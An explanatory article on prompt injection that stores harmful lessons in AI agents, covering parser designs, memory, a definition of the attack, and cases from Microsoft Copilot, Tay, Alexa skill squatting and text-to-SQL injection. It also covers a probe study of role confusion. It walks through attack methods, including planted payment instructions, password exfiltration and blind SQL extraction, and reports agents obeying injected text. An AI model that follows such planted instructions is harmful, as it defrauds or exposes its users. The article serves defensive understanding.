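# Prompt injection that teaches an agent to harm its users: how language input is misread, stored and spread, and how it is stopped

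## How an agent reads language and how it can be taught

An agent is a computer system, such as a voice assistant, email helper or chatbot that browses the web, that reads language and then acts or gives answers on someone's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone without authority over the agent supplies text that the agent treats as a command. The effect often ends with the conversation, but some agents store part of what they read. A single piece of text can then change later answers, including answers to people who never saw it. Whether this can happen depends on how the agent turns words into actions and where it stores what people teach it.

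An agent's natural language parser turns ordinary language into something the system can act on. Engineers build parsers in three main ways, which differ in how they handle the same request, "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow". *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) includes this request as an example of language that a computer should answer with an action.

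### A grammar that builds a program

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a small program, which a separate component, the executor, runs. The translation follows a grammar, which is a list of rules that each pair a pattern of words with a piece of program. For the calendar request, one rule might turn "4pm tomorrow" into a point in time, and another might turn "after" plus a point in time into the period that starts there. "My meetings" becomes the set of entries in the user's calendar, and another rule narrows that set to entries within the period. A final rule turns "cancel all" plus a set into a command to the calendar software to delete everything in the set.

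The same words often allow more than one program. "After 4pm tomorrow" could describe the meetings, or it could say when to do the cancelling, in which case the agent would wait until tomorrow afternoon and then clear the whole calendar. Parsers of the kind Liang describes choose by scoring. Each candidate derivation d, meaning one particular way of applying the rules, has features, such as how often it uses each rule, and each feature has a numerical weight. Multiplying features by weights and adding up gives the score, and the probability of a derivation is

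p(d) = exp(score(d)) / Σ exp(score(d′)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose the two readings of the calendar request differ by one rule each, with a weight of +1 on the rule for the sensible reading and −1 on its rival. The sensible reading then gets a probability of about 88% and the other about 12%.

During training, the developer supplies sentences with the outcomes they should produce, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour derivations whose programs produce those outcomes. This also favours derivations that reach the right outcome through incorrect steps.

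In this design, the program reads the calendar's contents only when it runs, and it treats them as data. If someone has named a meeting "delete everything", the executor handles those words as a title, and the parser never processes them.

### An intent classifier that picks an action

Commercial voice assistants used a simpler method. Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots*, a guide for developers of Alexa applications, defines an intent as an action that fulfils a spoken request, and slots as the details the action needs. The developer lists sample sentences with named gaps for these details. For a trip-planning intent, "I want to travel from Seattle to Portland next Friday" becomes a template with gaps for the departure city, the destination and the date.

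A calendar application could define an intent for cancelling meetings, with slots for a date and a start time. Given a request to cancel tomorrow's 4pm meeting, the application would select that intent, fill the slots with "tomorrow" and "4pm", and pass the result to code that the developer wrote in advance. A request can only select an action that the developer has already defined. A user could cancel everything except the meeting with Alice only if the developer had provided for exceptions.

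*Life after Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) explains how Alexa and Google Assistant interpreted spoken requests as of 2019. The software splits the transcribed speech into words, picks out names, compares the result with a tree of known phrasings, and chooses the branch with the highest confidence. Matching can tolerate small slips, so "open True Banks" still opens an application called True Bank. The tree combines the platform's own commands with templates from outside developers, and every user's speech passes through it. One developer's template can therefore affect how the assistant interprets a stranger's sentence.

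### A language model that reads one stream

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the tokens that should follow. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream that holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, earlier replies, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. Early models only continued the text they received, so a model given "What is 1+1?" might produce "What is 2+2?" instead of an answer. Users labelled lines "User:" and "Assistant:" to make an answer the most likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with role tags, which mark whether text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself.

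A role tag has a simple structure. In Harmony, the message format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, each message consists of an opening marker, the name of the role, a marker that introduces the content, the content itself, and a closing marker. The markers are tokens in the same stream as everything else.

Roles are also ranked. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) places its own system messages above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in it unless someone of higher rank has delegated authority to that text. This ranking is a target for training, and OpenAI acknowledges there that its production models do not yet fully meet it.

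A tool is a program that the model can call on, such as a web browser or a calendar. For the request about tomorrow's meetings, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The application puts a list of the available tools into the stream, followed by the user's request.
2. The model writes a message addressed to the calendar tool, asking for tomorrow's entries after 4pm, and stops.
3. The application runs the tool and adds the entries to the stream under a tool tag.
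4. The model receives the whole enlarged stream and writes the orders to delete those entries.
5. The application carries out the deletions and adds the results, and the model writes its reply to the user.

The calendar entries now pass through the parser. Other people may have written the titles and notes, and the model computes its next step from that text along with the rest of its input, with only a tag to distinguish them.

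The stream has a maximum length, called the context window. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows it, the software cuts the history but prioritizes keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still read. To get around this limit, an agent with long-term memory saves some text in one session, and the software puts that text back into the window in later ones.

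A single product can contain more than one parser. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes smart-home software that first compares a command with a list of known sentences. "Turn on the kitchen light" matches one and runs immediately. "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" could go to a language model, if the owner has set one up. The software also shares recent commands with the model, so a user who has said "Add milk to my shopping list" can continue with "Add rice". According to Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist*, a small change in wording can stop a sentence from matching. The user's phrasing can therefore affect which route a request takes and how exposed the agent is to other people's text.

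### Why designers want agents that users can teach

In *An agent for learning new natural language commands*, Azaria, Srivastava and colleagues argue for teachable agents on the grounds that a developer "cannot possibly anticipate all of an end user's needs". Their Learning by Instruction Agent (LIA) works with email and learns new commands through conversation.

*Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) gives a sample lesson for an agent called LIA. A user typed "forward charlie", which LIA could not parse, and LIA offered to learn it. The user then gave the steps: create an email, address it to Charlie, copy the subject and body of the current message, and send. LIA carried out the steps during the lesson and stored the sequence. Its learning algorithm also matched "charlie" in the command to one part of the stored program and replaced that part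 with a parameter, so LIA could then forward mail to any contact.

Azaria and colleagues tested LIA on 123 people recruited online, who were asked to handle twelve emails containing requests. Although no task required teaching, 46 of the 50 people who finished taught LIA new commands and reused them. One participant, who kept typing "read" instead of "read email", taught LIA to accept the shorter form. They estimated the average time saved at about 12 minutes, or 39.4% of the time spent on the main task.

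That figure is an estimate. The researchers counted the steps that taught commands had replaced and multiplied by 14 seconds a step; they did not time a second group without the teaching feature. Participants who finished took about 30 minutes on average, so the estimate implies about 43 minutes without teaching, and the saving is closer to 28% of that longer time. That is still a large gain for an optional feature, and people with no programming experience benefited too.

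Language models can interpret far more phrasings than LIA could, but a model comes from its developer with no information about a particular person's contacts, habits or preferences. In its August 2026 announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic says the benefit of memory is that users have less to re-explain.

### Where the lesson is kept

A lesson can become a new grammar rule in the agent's parser, as in LIA. The system's designers decide who can write such rules and who receives them. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) describes Voxelurn, a block-building program opened to a community of users, in which anyone can define a command that is then added to everyone else's parser. Azaria and colleagues hoped that millions of users would program devices together, but they warned that some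 taught commands might be confusing or even adversarial, and that somebody would have to decide which ones to share.

Each rule is a separate entry, so an operator can find and delete it. Deleting the rule may not remove all of the lesson's effects, because LIA also adds each lesson to its training examples and retrains the parser's weights. Complete removal would also require deleting the example and retraining.

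A language-model agent can keep a lesson as a note in long-term memory. The user may ask for the note, or the product may write it automatically. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* reports that Claude generates memories automatically unless the user turns this off. Outside material that the agent reads can also end up in memory. In consumer products, a saved note usually affects the account holder, but its effects within that account can be wide. Anthropic now uses one memory for both its chat product and Claude Cowork, which runs tasks for the user, so something saved in a chat is present when Cowork acts.

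Users can read, edit or delete saved text, but copies make information harder to remove. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it. To remove a fact, they must delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then clear the fact from any other chats, files and connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

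**Trained weights.** A language model's weights play the same role as those in Liang's formula, but there are billions of them and no accompanying list of rules. Only the developer can run the training that changes them, though users supply some of the training data. OpenAI may train on chats and saved memories when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business and education customers. Ratings can also shape the weights through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rated well.

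A change to the weights affects everyone who uses that version of the model. It is also the hardest kind of lesson to erase, because it is spread across many weights and there is no entry to delete. To remove it, the developer has to train the model further or go back to an earlier copy. Turning off the training setting keeps a user's chats out of later training but doesn't change the existing weights.

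### From a piece of text to a harmed user

An attack that teaches an agent to harm its users has four steps. The agent reads a piece of text as a command, the system stores the text's content, the agent later uses that content, and the resulting answer or action harms a user.

Suppose a stranger sends a meeting invitation whose notes include a sentence about where payments should go, worded like a standing request from the calendar's owner. When the owner asks the agent to cancel tomorrow's late meetings, the agent retrieves the entries with their notes, treats the sentence as the owner's request and saves it to memory. The owner notices only that the meetings are gone. Weeks later, the owner asks the agent to pay an invoice. The software loads the saved sentence into the context window, and the agent sends the money to the stranger.

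The attack fails if any one of the steps fails. The model may treat the notes only as information, or the product may refuse to save anything that came from an invitation. The owner may find the entry and delete it in time, or the agent may have to show the account number and wait for approval before it pays. Where the lesson is stored also determines when it takes effect. A grammar rule takes effect when someone uses a matching phrase, and saved text does so when the software loads it, while trained weights affect every answer.

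## What counts as teaching an agent to harm its users

In the calendar example, the money would have gone astray in the same way if the owner had typed the wrong account number into the meeting notes. That would have been a mistake by someone entitled to give the order. A definition of the attack therefore has to cover who wrote the text as well as what the agent did with it. Research on such attacks comes from several fields that share no definition, but four conditions together pick out the relevant cases:

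1. The input comes from someone without authority over how the agent treats other people.
2. The agent's parser gives the input more authority than its author has.
3. The system stores the effect, so it outlasts the conversation.
4. A reply or action that results from it later harms another user.

Authority here means what the agent's operator permits, which can be less than what the software allows. For example, a ChatGPT user is allowed to choose how the model talks to them, but not what it tells other customers. The harmed user can be a single person, such as the owner of one inbox, as long as that person isn't the attacker.

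Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that meets all four conditions. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the steps. Copilot copied every email a user received into a database, which it searched when answering questions. The researchers probed Copilot to learn which labels it used to mark extracts from documents. They then emailed a user at the target organisation, disguising the harmful part of the message so that the reader would not notice it. That part contained the labels and false bank details for a company. When the user later asked for the company's bank details, Copilot retrieved the email, and the false account number looked to the model like an extract from a real document. The message also contained instructions to cite only this email and disregard other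 files.

Anyone may email an employee, but a stranger has no authority over the organisation's payment records. Copilot treated the email as if it had that authority. If it had said that the account number came from an outside email, the user would have had a reason to check, and the second condition would not have been met.

### Where the name comes from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of a weakness in GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked the model to translate a text that contained an instruction to stop translating and print something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside warned it that the text might contain such tricks.

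The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a username. This works because the program builds its command by joining the developer's text to the attacker's, and applications built on GPT-3 built their prompts the same way. Database programmers prevent the attack by sending the command and the input separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design.

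Willison made the term "prompt injection" popular but did not coin it. He credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who used it on 13 May 2022 in a question about services built on GPT-3 (Willison, 2025).

In these early cases, the attacker typed directly into the application, and the main victim was the company running it. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot did not retain the injected instructions for its next reply.

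*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions where an agent is likely to retrieve them while handling an ordinary user's request. This lets an outsider reach other people's conversations. The researchers put invisible text on a web page, and it affected Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, when the chatbot read the page for a user. They also pointed out that an injection could persist across sessions if the agent copied it into memory.

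In some of the delivery methods they list, the victim submits the injected instructions. A website can add hidden instructions to text that a user copies and pastes into a chatbot. The instructions then arrive in the user's message, with the user's role tag. They still meet the first condition, because it depends on who wrote the text, not who delivered it.

### Neighbouring attacks and accidents

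Without the storage condition, the definition would include every indirect prompt injection. An injection that isn't stored can still do serious damage, for instance by making an email assistant send private messages to a stranger, but it leaves nothing in the agent to find and remove after the conversation ends. A stored injection is closer to what MITRE calls persistence, in which an attacker keeps access to a system across restarts and other interruptions. However, an attacker who has planted a false account number doesn't need further access.

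The product's design determines where a conversation ends. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions planted in an agent's memory or in a chat thread that the agent keeps rereading. According to MITRE's *Thread*, a thread may continue over several sessions, and poisoning a shared thread may affect several users. A colleague who opens a shared thread the next morning can therefore be the later user, since the thread stores the planted instructions.

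A jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards so that the person typing gets something the model would otherwise refuse to give. The attacker and the recipient are the same person, so the fourth condition is not met. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the post's definitions, which separate the two by target. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. These definitions do not specify who is harmed. An attacker could store a jailbreak in a shared agent so that the agent drops its safeguards for the next person, which would meet all four conditions.

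An insider, such as an employee whose job is to prepare training data, can add harmful examples to that data without the parser making any error. The system gives the data exactly the authority that the employer gave the employee, so the employer needs other protections, such as a second person's approval for each change. The same employee would count as an outsider when using a channel they have no right to use, such as a customer's chat window.

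Insiders can also do this in good faith, by choosing unsuitable material. An IBM researcher with the authority to teach Watson, the company's question-answering system, once fed it the whole Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. The Washington Post (2016) recounts that Watson picked up profanity and used some of it in a test answer, and that the team removed the dictionary.

An honest mistake by a user without such authority is harder to classify. Suppose someone tells a shared office assistant the wrong deadline for expense claims, and the assistant saves it as company policy. Colleagues who rely on it lose their refunds. All four conditions hold, but they describe a way for an agent to fail, and the failure is an attack only if the author meant to cause it. Intent matters more for blame than for prevention, since an assistant that accepted policy only from the finance department would have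 stopped both the honest mistake and a deliberate lie.

The definition also leaves out ordinary misinformation. An agent may read a false claim on a web page, save it with a note of where it came from, and later report it as that page's claim. The user might still believe it and be harmed by it, but the agent has not given the page more authority than it had. Without the second condition, every false page an agent cited would count as an attack on its users.

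### Microsoft's Tay

Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it fits the definition less neatly than many retellings imply. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016 to chat with young Americans on Twitter and other services, and said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). Within hours, users, some of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, got Tay to post racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

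Many of Tay's worst posts repeated text that users had dictated. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. When Tay declined to comment, the user switched to a game in which Tay repeated whatever followed the words "repeat after me". The Verge searched through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, and its article *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributed many of the nastiest to this kind of copying.

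These echoes meet the first two conditions. Strangers had no authority over what Microsoft's account published, but the software let them dictate it. The posts they prompted could also hurt other people. According to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016), Tay insulted Zoe Quinn, a frequent target of the online harassment campaign Gamergate, after another user prompted it to. But Tay could echo a sentence without storing anything. Although the tweet stayed on Twitter until someone deleted it, it need not have changed Tay's answer to the next person. On the available evidence, the echoes were one-off prompt injections with a public audience.

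In other posts, Tay did more than repeat users' words. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which Tay was asked whether the Holocaust had happened and answered "It was made up". Tay also called feminism a "cult" and wrote "i love feminism now" within the same 15 hours.

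A post like these would meet the definition if Tay had learned it from an earlier hostile user and it then harmed someone else. But the post could have other origins. Microsoft built Tay from public data and material by professional comedians, and the public data may have contained such phrases despite the company's filtering. Tay may also have strung together associated words, even if no such sentence was in its data. In some conversations, the same user's earlier messages could have shaped the reply, although The Verge describes the conversation before the Gervais answer as unremarkable. Tay's contradictory remarks about feminism are weak evidence either way, because a bot that had learned from thousands of quarrelling users would produce them, and so would one trained on a mixed collection of public posts.

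After users made a sustained effort to teach Tay to support Gamergate, it told one of them "i think i do". It later answered questions about the campaign with nearly identical condemnations, which The Washington Post took as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. If so, at least one change in Tay's behaviour that day came from people with full authority to make it.

Observers disagreed about whether Tay had learned anything from its attackers. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed their hate speech as part of its learning process. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) argues the opposite, based on a review of tens of thousands of tweets in which the objectionable ones were almost always dictated to Tay. It cites Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who traced the repeating function to ALICE, an open-source library of scripted chatbot rules, or to a similar library. A leftover rule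 would explain the echoes but not the Gervais answer, which flyingpenguin treats as a rare case of illogic. MITRE's account, as reproduced by PromptRiskDB, combines the two views. It states that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, which would mean that Tay also stored and learned from each phrase it echoed.

Microsoft's explanations do not go that far. The company first said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggests learning. A spokesperson then told eWeek of a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills" (*Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants*, 2016), which sounds more like the repeating game. Finally, the company said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but Vanian (2016) pointed out in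 *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that he did not say what the oversight was.

These accounts do not establish whether one person's messages changed Tay's replies to others during those 16 hours, or whether echoed sentences entered its training data. Asking the launch version and the last version the same questions would help considerably to answer this. Until someone with access does that, the posts that were not echoes remain possible but unconfirmed cases of the attack. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a 2022 chatbot built to learn from its users, is a better-documented example of such learning.

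### A private persona and a planted advertisement

Suppose a user teaches a chatbot to insult him whenever he asks for help, and only he ever sees the insults. The chatbot stores the lesson, but he has authority over how it speaks to him. The insults might still harm him, and a company could reasonably refuse to provide them, but that is a question about what people may ask for themselves.

The answer changes if the persona reaches anyone else. On a shared household speaker, his family would hear the insults too, and he had no authority to choose that for them. It also changes if someone else wrote the persona. Greshake and colleagues warn that attackers could persuade people to try prompts containing instructions in a language they don't read. A user tricked into pasting in a cruel persona this way would be the victim of the attack, even if nobody else saw the insults.

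A company that plants a recommendation for its own product raises a different problem. If the company runs the agent, it has authority over the agent's answers, so a hidden preference for its own products is deceptive advertising by an insider. An outside company could instead hide an instruction on its website telling visitors' assistants to remember its product as the best choice, a practice Microsoft described in a 2026 report. If an assistant saves the instruction, the first three conditions clearly hold.

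Whether the user suffers harm is less obvious, because the product may be good. Greshake and colleagues list undisclosed advertisements among the threats and warn that people may rely too heavily on a chatbot's impartiality, a concern that applies even when the product is good. The user asked for a comparison, received what amounts to an unpaid advertisement, and has no reason to discount it. The harm is slight if the product is shampoo but could be serious if it is a loan or a medicine.

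It makes more sense to count the hidden influence itself as the harm than to require a measurable loss before calling this an attack. The size of the loss can then measure how bad the attack was. If a loss were required, the same stored sentence would be an attack on one customer and harmless to another, depending on what each would otherwise have bought. The agent's designer has to decide whether to save the sentence before anyone can know what that would have been.

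## How text is mistaken for a command

An agent can store a harmful lesson only if its parser first gives someone's words more authority than that person has. A voice assistant can send a user's request to the wrong application because a stranger registered one with a similar name. Software that turns questions into database queries can copy part of a question into the query, where the database runs it as code. A language model can process text from a web page much as if the user had typed it.

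### A similar name in a shared list

Alexa and Google Assistant matched each spoken request against a tree of phrases that outside developers could add to. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a banking skill, Amazon's term for an Alexa application, called "The True Bank Skill". An attacker registers "The Truth Bank Skill", which adds a branch to the tree at the word "truth". A user who misspeaks while asking for the real bank then installs the attacker's skill, and Alexa gives little or no indication of which one is running.

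The device's owner gives the command and is authorized to do so. The attacker never addresses the device, and the attacker's phrase only changes which application receives the command. That application could then claim there is a payment problem and ask for a password. If it has captured a command meant for a garage door, it could do nothing and leave the door open. The phrase stays in the tree until someone removes it, so this attack involves storage from the start.

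To find out how many applications were exposed, the researchers built LipFuzzer, a tool that generates likely slips of the tongue. It takes a developer's published command and alters its sounds, vocabulary or grammar, using a statistical model of the errors people make. Users make such errors easily. One study participant turned "Airport Security Line Wait Times" into "Airport Line Wait Times". Developers are poor at predicting these errors. Sixty people with some technical background, asked to list possible slips, came up with about two per command, while LipFuzzer produced between nine and ten.

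LipFuzzer found at least one likely slip in the commands of 26,790 of 32,892 Alexa skills and 2,295 of 2,328 Google Assistant applications. The researchers then tested a random sample by playing slips to real devices, and confirmed a problem in 715 of 1,000 Alexa skills (71.5%) and 59 of 200 Google applications (29.5%).

The percentages measure how many applications were open to hijacking, not how many were hijacked. The test counted a skill as vulnerable if Alexa replied that it couldn't find the skill, but an attacker would still have to register the mistaken name to exploit this. The percentages may be too low, because the researchers did not count silence as a failure, and silence was common, especially on Google's platform. Google always accepted near matches, while Alexa did so only after a user had installed a skill, which may explain part of the gap between the two platforms.

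A smaller test came closer to a real attack. The researchers uploaded their own True Bank skill to the Alexa store, along with four imitations whose names came from LipFuzzer. They recorded 30 people trying to use the original and played the recordings to Alexa, which opened three of the four imitations. They later removed all the skills.

A voice assistant can also mishear a user who speaks correctly. Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) sent recordings of 188 words by 60 speakers to Alexa, repeating each recording 50 times. Alexa transcribed 68.9% of the samples correctly. For 24 of the words, it was wrong more than half the time and usually produced the same wrong word. An attacker can therefore register a skill under the wrong word that Alexa is likely to hear. Alexa often heard "facts" as "fax", so someone asking for a skill called "cat facts" could reach one called "cat fax". When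 a skill named "Am X" existed, Alexa chose it over the real American Express skill, "Amex", every time. The fake skill could then show a copy of the company's login page.

Kumar and colleagues ran these attacks only in a developer's test environment. In the public store, they found pairs of skills with names that could be confused, including "Phish Geek", about the band Phish, and "Fish Geek", about fish. A reviewer of "Phish Geek" complained of getting facts about fish. The researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen such a name to capture another skill's users.

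The two studies place the error at different stages. To separate the stages, Zhang and colleagues collected 119 spoken commands that Alexa had handled wrongly. Pairs of workers agreed on a transcript for 109 of them, and the researchers played those transcripts to Alexa in a clear synthetic voice. Alexa still handled 84 of the 109 wrongly. Most of the other 25 errors came from accents. Better speech recognition would have fixed only a minority of the failures. In the rest, Alexa received the words the user had said, but these differed slightly from the words the developer had registered.

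### A value that becomes code

In the calendar example, a meeting named "delete everything" did no harm because the executor handled the title as data. That protection is lost if the parser writes its program out as text that a second program must parse. Text-to-SQL systems, for example, translate a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database then parses the query.

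*On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a small table of *Harry Potter* characters and their affiliations. If a user asks which wizard's affiliation is Death Eaters, the system should produce a query that selects names from the table where the affiliation equals 'Death Eaters'. The database uses the quotation marks to identify where the value begins and ends.

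The attack uses the copying of that value:

1. The attacker asks the same question but replaces "Death Eaters" with a string that contains a quotation mark and some database code.
2. The text-to-SQL system copies the string into the query unchanged, just as it would copy a name.
3. The database takes the attacker's quotation mark as the end of the value.
4. The database runs the rest of the string as part of the query.

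The model copied the value accurately when it translated the question into a query, but the text had a different meaning in SQL.

The researchers got six commercial applications to write harmful database queries. The applications included an early ChatGPT and Baidu-UNIT, a Chinese platform on which companies build customer-service bots. Some queries revealed details of the database, some would delete its list of users and permissions, and others would keep the server busy for years. Five of the applications only wrote queries and left customers to run them, so the researchers tested that output on their own database. Those queries would harm a customer only if the customer ran them without checks.

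Baidu-UNIT ran the queries itself and had several protections. Its database was read-only, it withheld answers that contained database details, and it appeared to strip suspicious symbols from questions. But it did not clean the contents of table cells, so the researchers put their code in a cell of the table they uploaded, and the system treated it as a value to look up. Because the bot withheld database details, they extracted the database's username through a series of yes-or-no questions. The bot listed every wizard in the table when a guess about the username's length was right, and found no match when it was wrong. Repeating this for each character revealed the whole name. Another query made one server stop responding.

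The cleaning step failed because it treated stored material as safe. A customer's table can hold text written by anyone, such as a name typed into a web form. An agent that checks what users type but not its own records has the same weakness.

Peng and colleagues suggest building a defence on prepared statements, which protect databases from SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately. The database works out the structure of a query containing a placeholder before it receives the value, so the value can't change that structure. A text-to-SQL system could likewise extract the values from a question and send them as data.

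This would stop the copying attack, but some of the results had a different cause. Given one malicious question about wizards, an application called Text2SQL left out the wizards altogether and returned only the command to delete the permissions database. There was no value to put in a gap, because the model had made the attacker's command the whole query. Another application, AI2SQL, responded to a garbled question by adding a condition that is always true, a common ingredient of SQL injection, although neither the question nor the table contained it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the pattern from its training data. That query was not valid SQL, so it would not have run. Both cases show that separating values from code protects a database only if something trustworthy writes the code. (The same researchers also planted hidden commands through training data, which requires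 access to the data and not merely a question.)

### Text that resembles the user's

A language model computes each new token from the whole stream of text, with no separate stage at which text becomes code. It is supposed to use the role tags to identify which parts are instructions. Ye and colleagues tested whether this works by examining the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

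The researchers built a role probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state which role a token belongs to. To train it, they took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The wording was identical in all five versions, so only the effects of the tags could distinguish them. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could have learned to recognize the style and ignore the tag, because text under the user tag also tends to sound like a user.

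The probe scores each role and turns the scores into probabilities in the same way as Liang's parser, using the numbers in the hidden state as features. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness" and the probability for the tool role "Toolness".

These probes had learned only from tags, yet they also responded to style. When the researchers removed every tag from a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe still scored the model's reasoning at 83% on average for the reasoning role, compared with 85% when the tags were present. They suggest that tags and style change the hidden state in much the same direction, so a probe that detects one also detects the other.

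A simplified example with invented numbers shows how style can outweigh a tag. Suppose there are only two roles, user and tool, and the probe calculates Userness from a single number, x, as 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A user tag adds 3 to x and a tool tag subtracts 3. For neutral text, Userness is about 95% under the user tag and 5% under the tool tag, so the probe looks accurate. Now suppose that phrasing typical of users adds 5. Under a tool tag, x becomes 2 and Userness rises to 88%, because the style adds more to x than the tag subtracts.

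Measurements on real models gave similar figures. The researchers processed user messages from 200 real conversations twice, once under the correct tag and once with the whole conversation under a tool tag. The second arrangement simulates an agent retrieving a web page that contains text written like a user's request.

| Model | Userness under user tag | Userness under tool tag | Toolness under tool tag |
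|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tags controlled how the models represented the text, the middle column would be close to zero and the last close to 100%. Changing the tag affected assistant-style text even less, with 85% to 98% of the probability remaining on the assistant role under a tool tag.

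Tags can also fail to give the developer's instructions their proper authority. Earlier research found that system instructions lose priority as they get longer. A possible reason is that tokens further into the text score progressively lower as system text on the probes. Inserting more system tags does not restore the score.

These results don't show that a model will obey the text, so the researchers tested how the scores relate to behaviour by attacking an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. They asked it to summarise a Wikipedia article that contained a hidden command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers stated who had written the command, some used the message format of another company's model, and others contained irrelevant text. Wrappers that attributed the command to the user made up 24%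 of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

The researchers sampled 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the Userness of the command, excluding the wrapper's tokens. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest. Userness still predicted success after they adjusted for the role each wrapper named. Small differences in formatting and spacing affected both Userness and whether the agent sent the file.

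In an earlier round of 100 attacks per model, ordinary injected commands succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b but no more than 2% of the time against the other models. One of these was gpt-oss-120b, even though the table shows that it too represents user-style text under a tool tag mostly as the user's. So confusion about a text's source is not enough for an attack to succeed. Ye and colleagues think models resist familiar attacks because training has taught them to recognise typical wording, and that new wording can therefore get through.

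### Cause or correlation

Userness could predict an injection's success without causing it, because some other property of the text might both raise the probe's userness score and make the model obey.

The paper's strongest evidence that style causes the misreading comes from rewording text. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues added passages in the style of a model's own reasoning to harmful requests, and models often acted on the passages as if they were their own conclusions. When another model reworded the passages in ordinary prose but kept the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also changed one feature at a time. The success rate fell to 42% when they replaced a single two-word phrase, to 58% when they changed the pronouns, and to 26% when they turned clipped fragments into full sentences.

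Since the argument stayed the same, this is good evidence that wording affects obedience. It is weaker evidence that the model obeyed because the wording made it misidentify the text's source, because rewording also changes how fluent, forceful or familiar a passage is, and any of these could also have affected obedience.

Mogford, a security tester, repeated the main experiments on one home graphics card and got results in the same direction. Mogford then tried to change the model's internal role signal without altering the text, using activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs. Pushing the signal up or down had almost no effect on whether attacks succeeded. But even a pattern built specifically to make the model comply barely changed the results, so the method was too weak for this to count as evidence against the paper.

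Mogford also tried a stronger method, replacing the hidden states of successful attack passages with those of their reworded versions. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Two other observations counted against the paper's explanation. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded passages lay outside the directions that the role probe measures, and the probe stopped predicting success when Mogford compared only passages in the same style. Having tested 16 harmful questions on one model, Mogford concluded that the matter was unresolved.

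One of the paper's authors replied that the probe is only a measuring instrument. The paper claims that confusion about roles causes injections to succeed, not that the direction the probe found controls the model. The reply relies on the password-file experiment, which changed only the wrapper around the command. Any other explanation of the results would have to involve a factor that varies with real role tags, responds to false claims about who is speaking, and influences obedience. The author argued that such a factor would be the model's perception of roles, or part of it, but conceded that the rewording test is harder to interpret because rewording changes many things at once.

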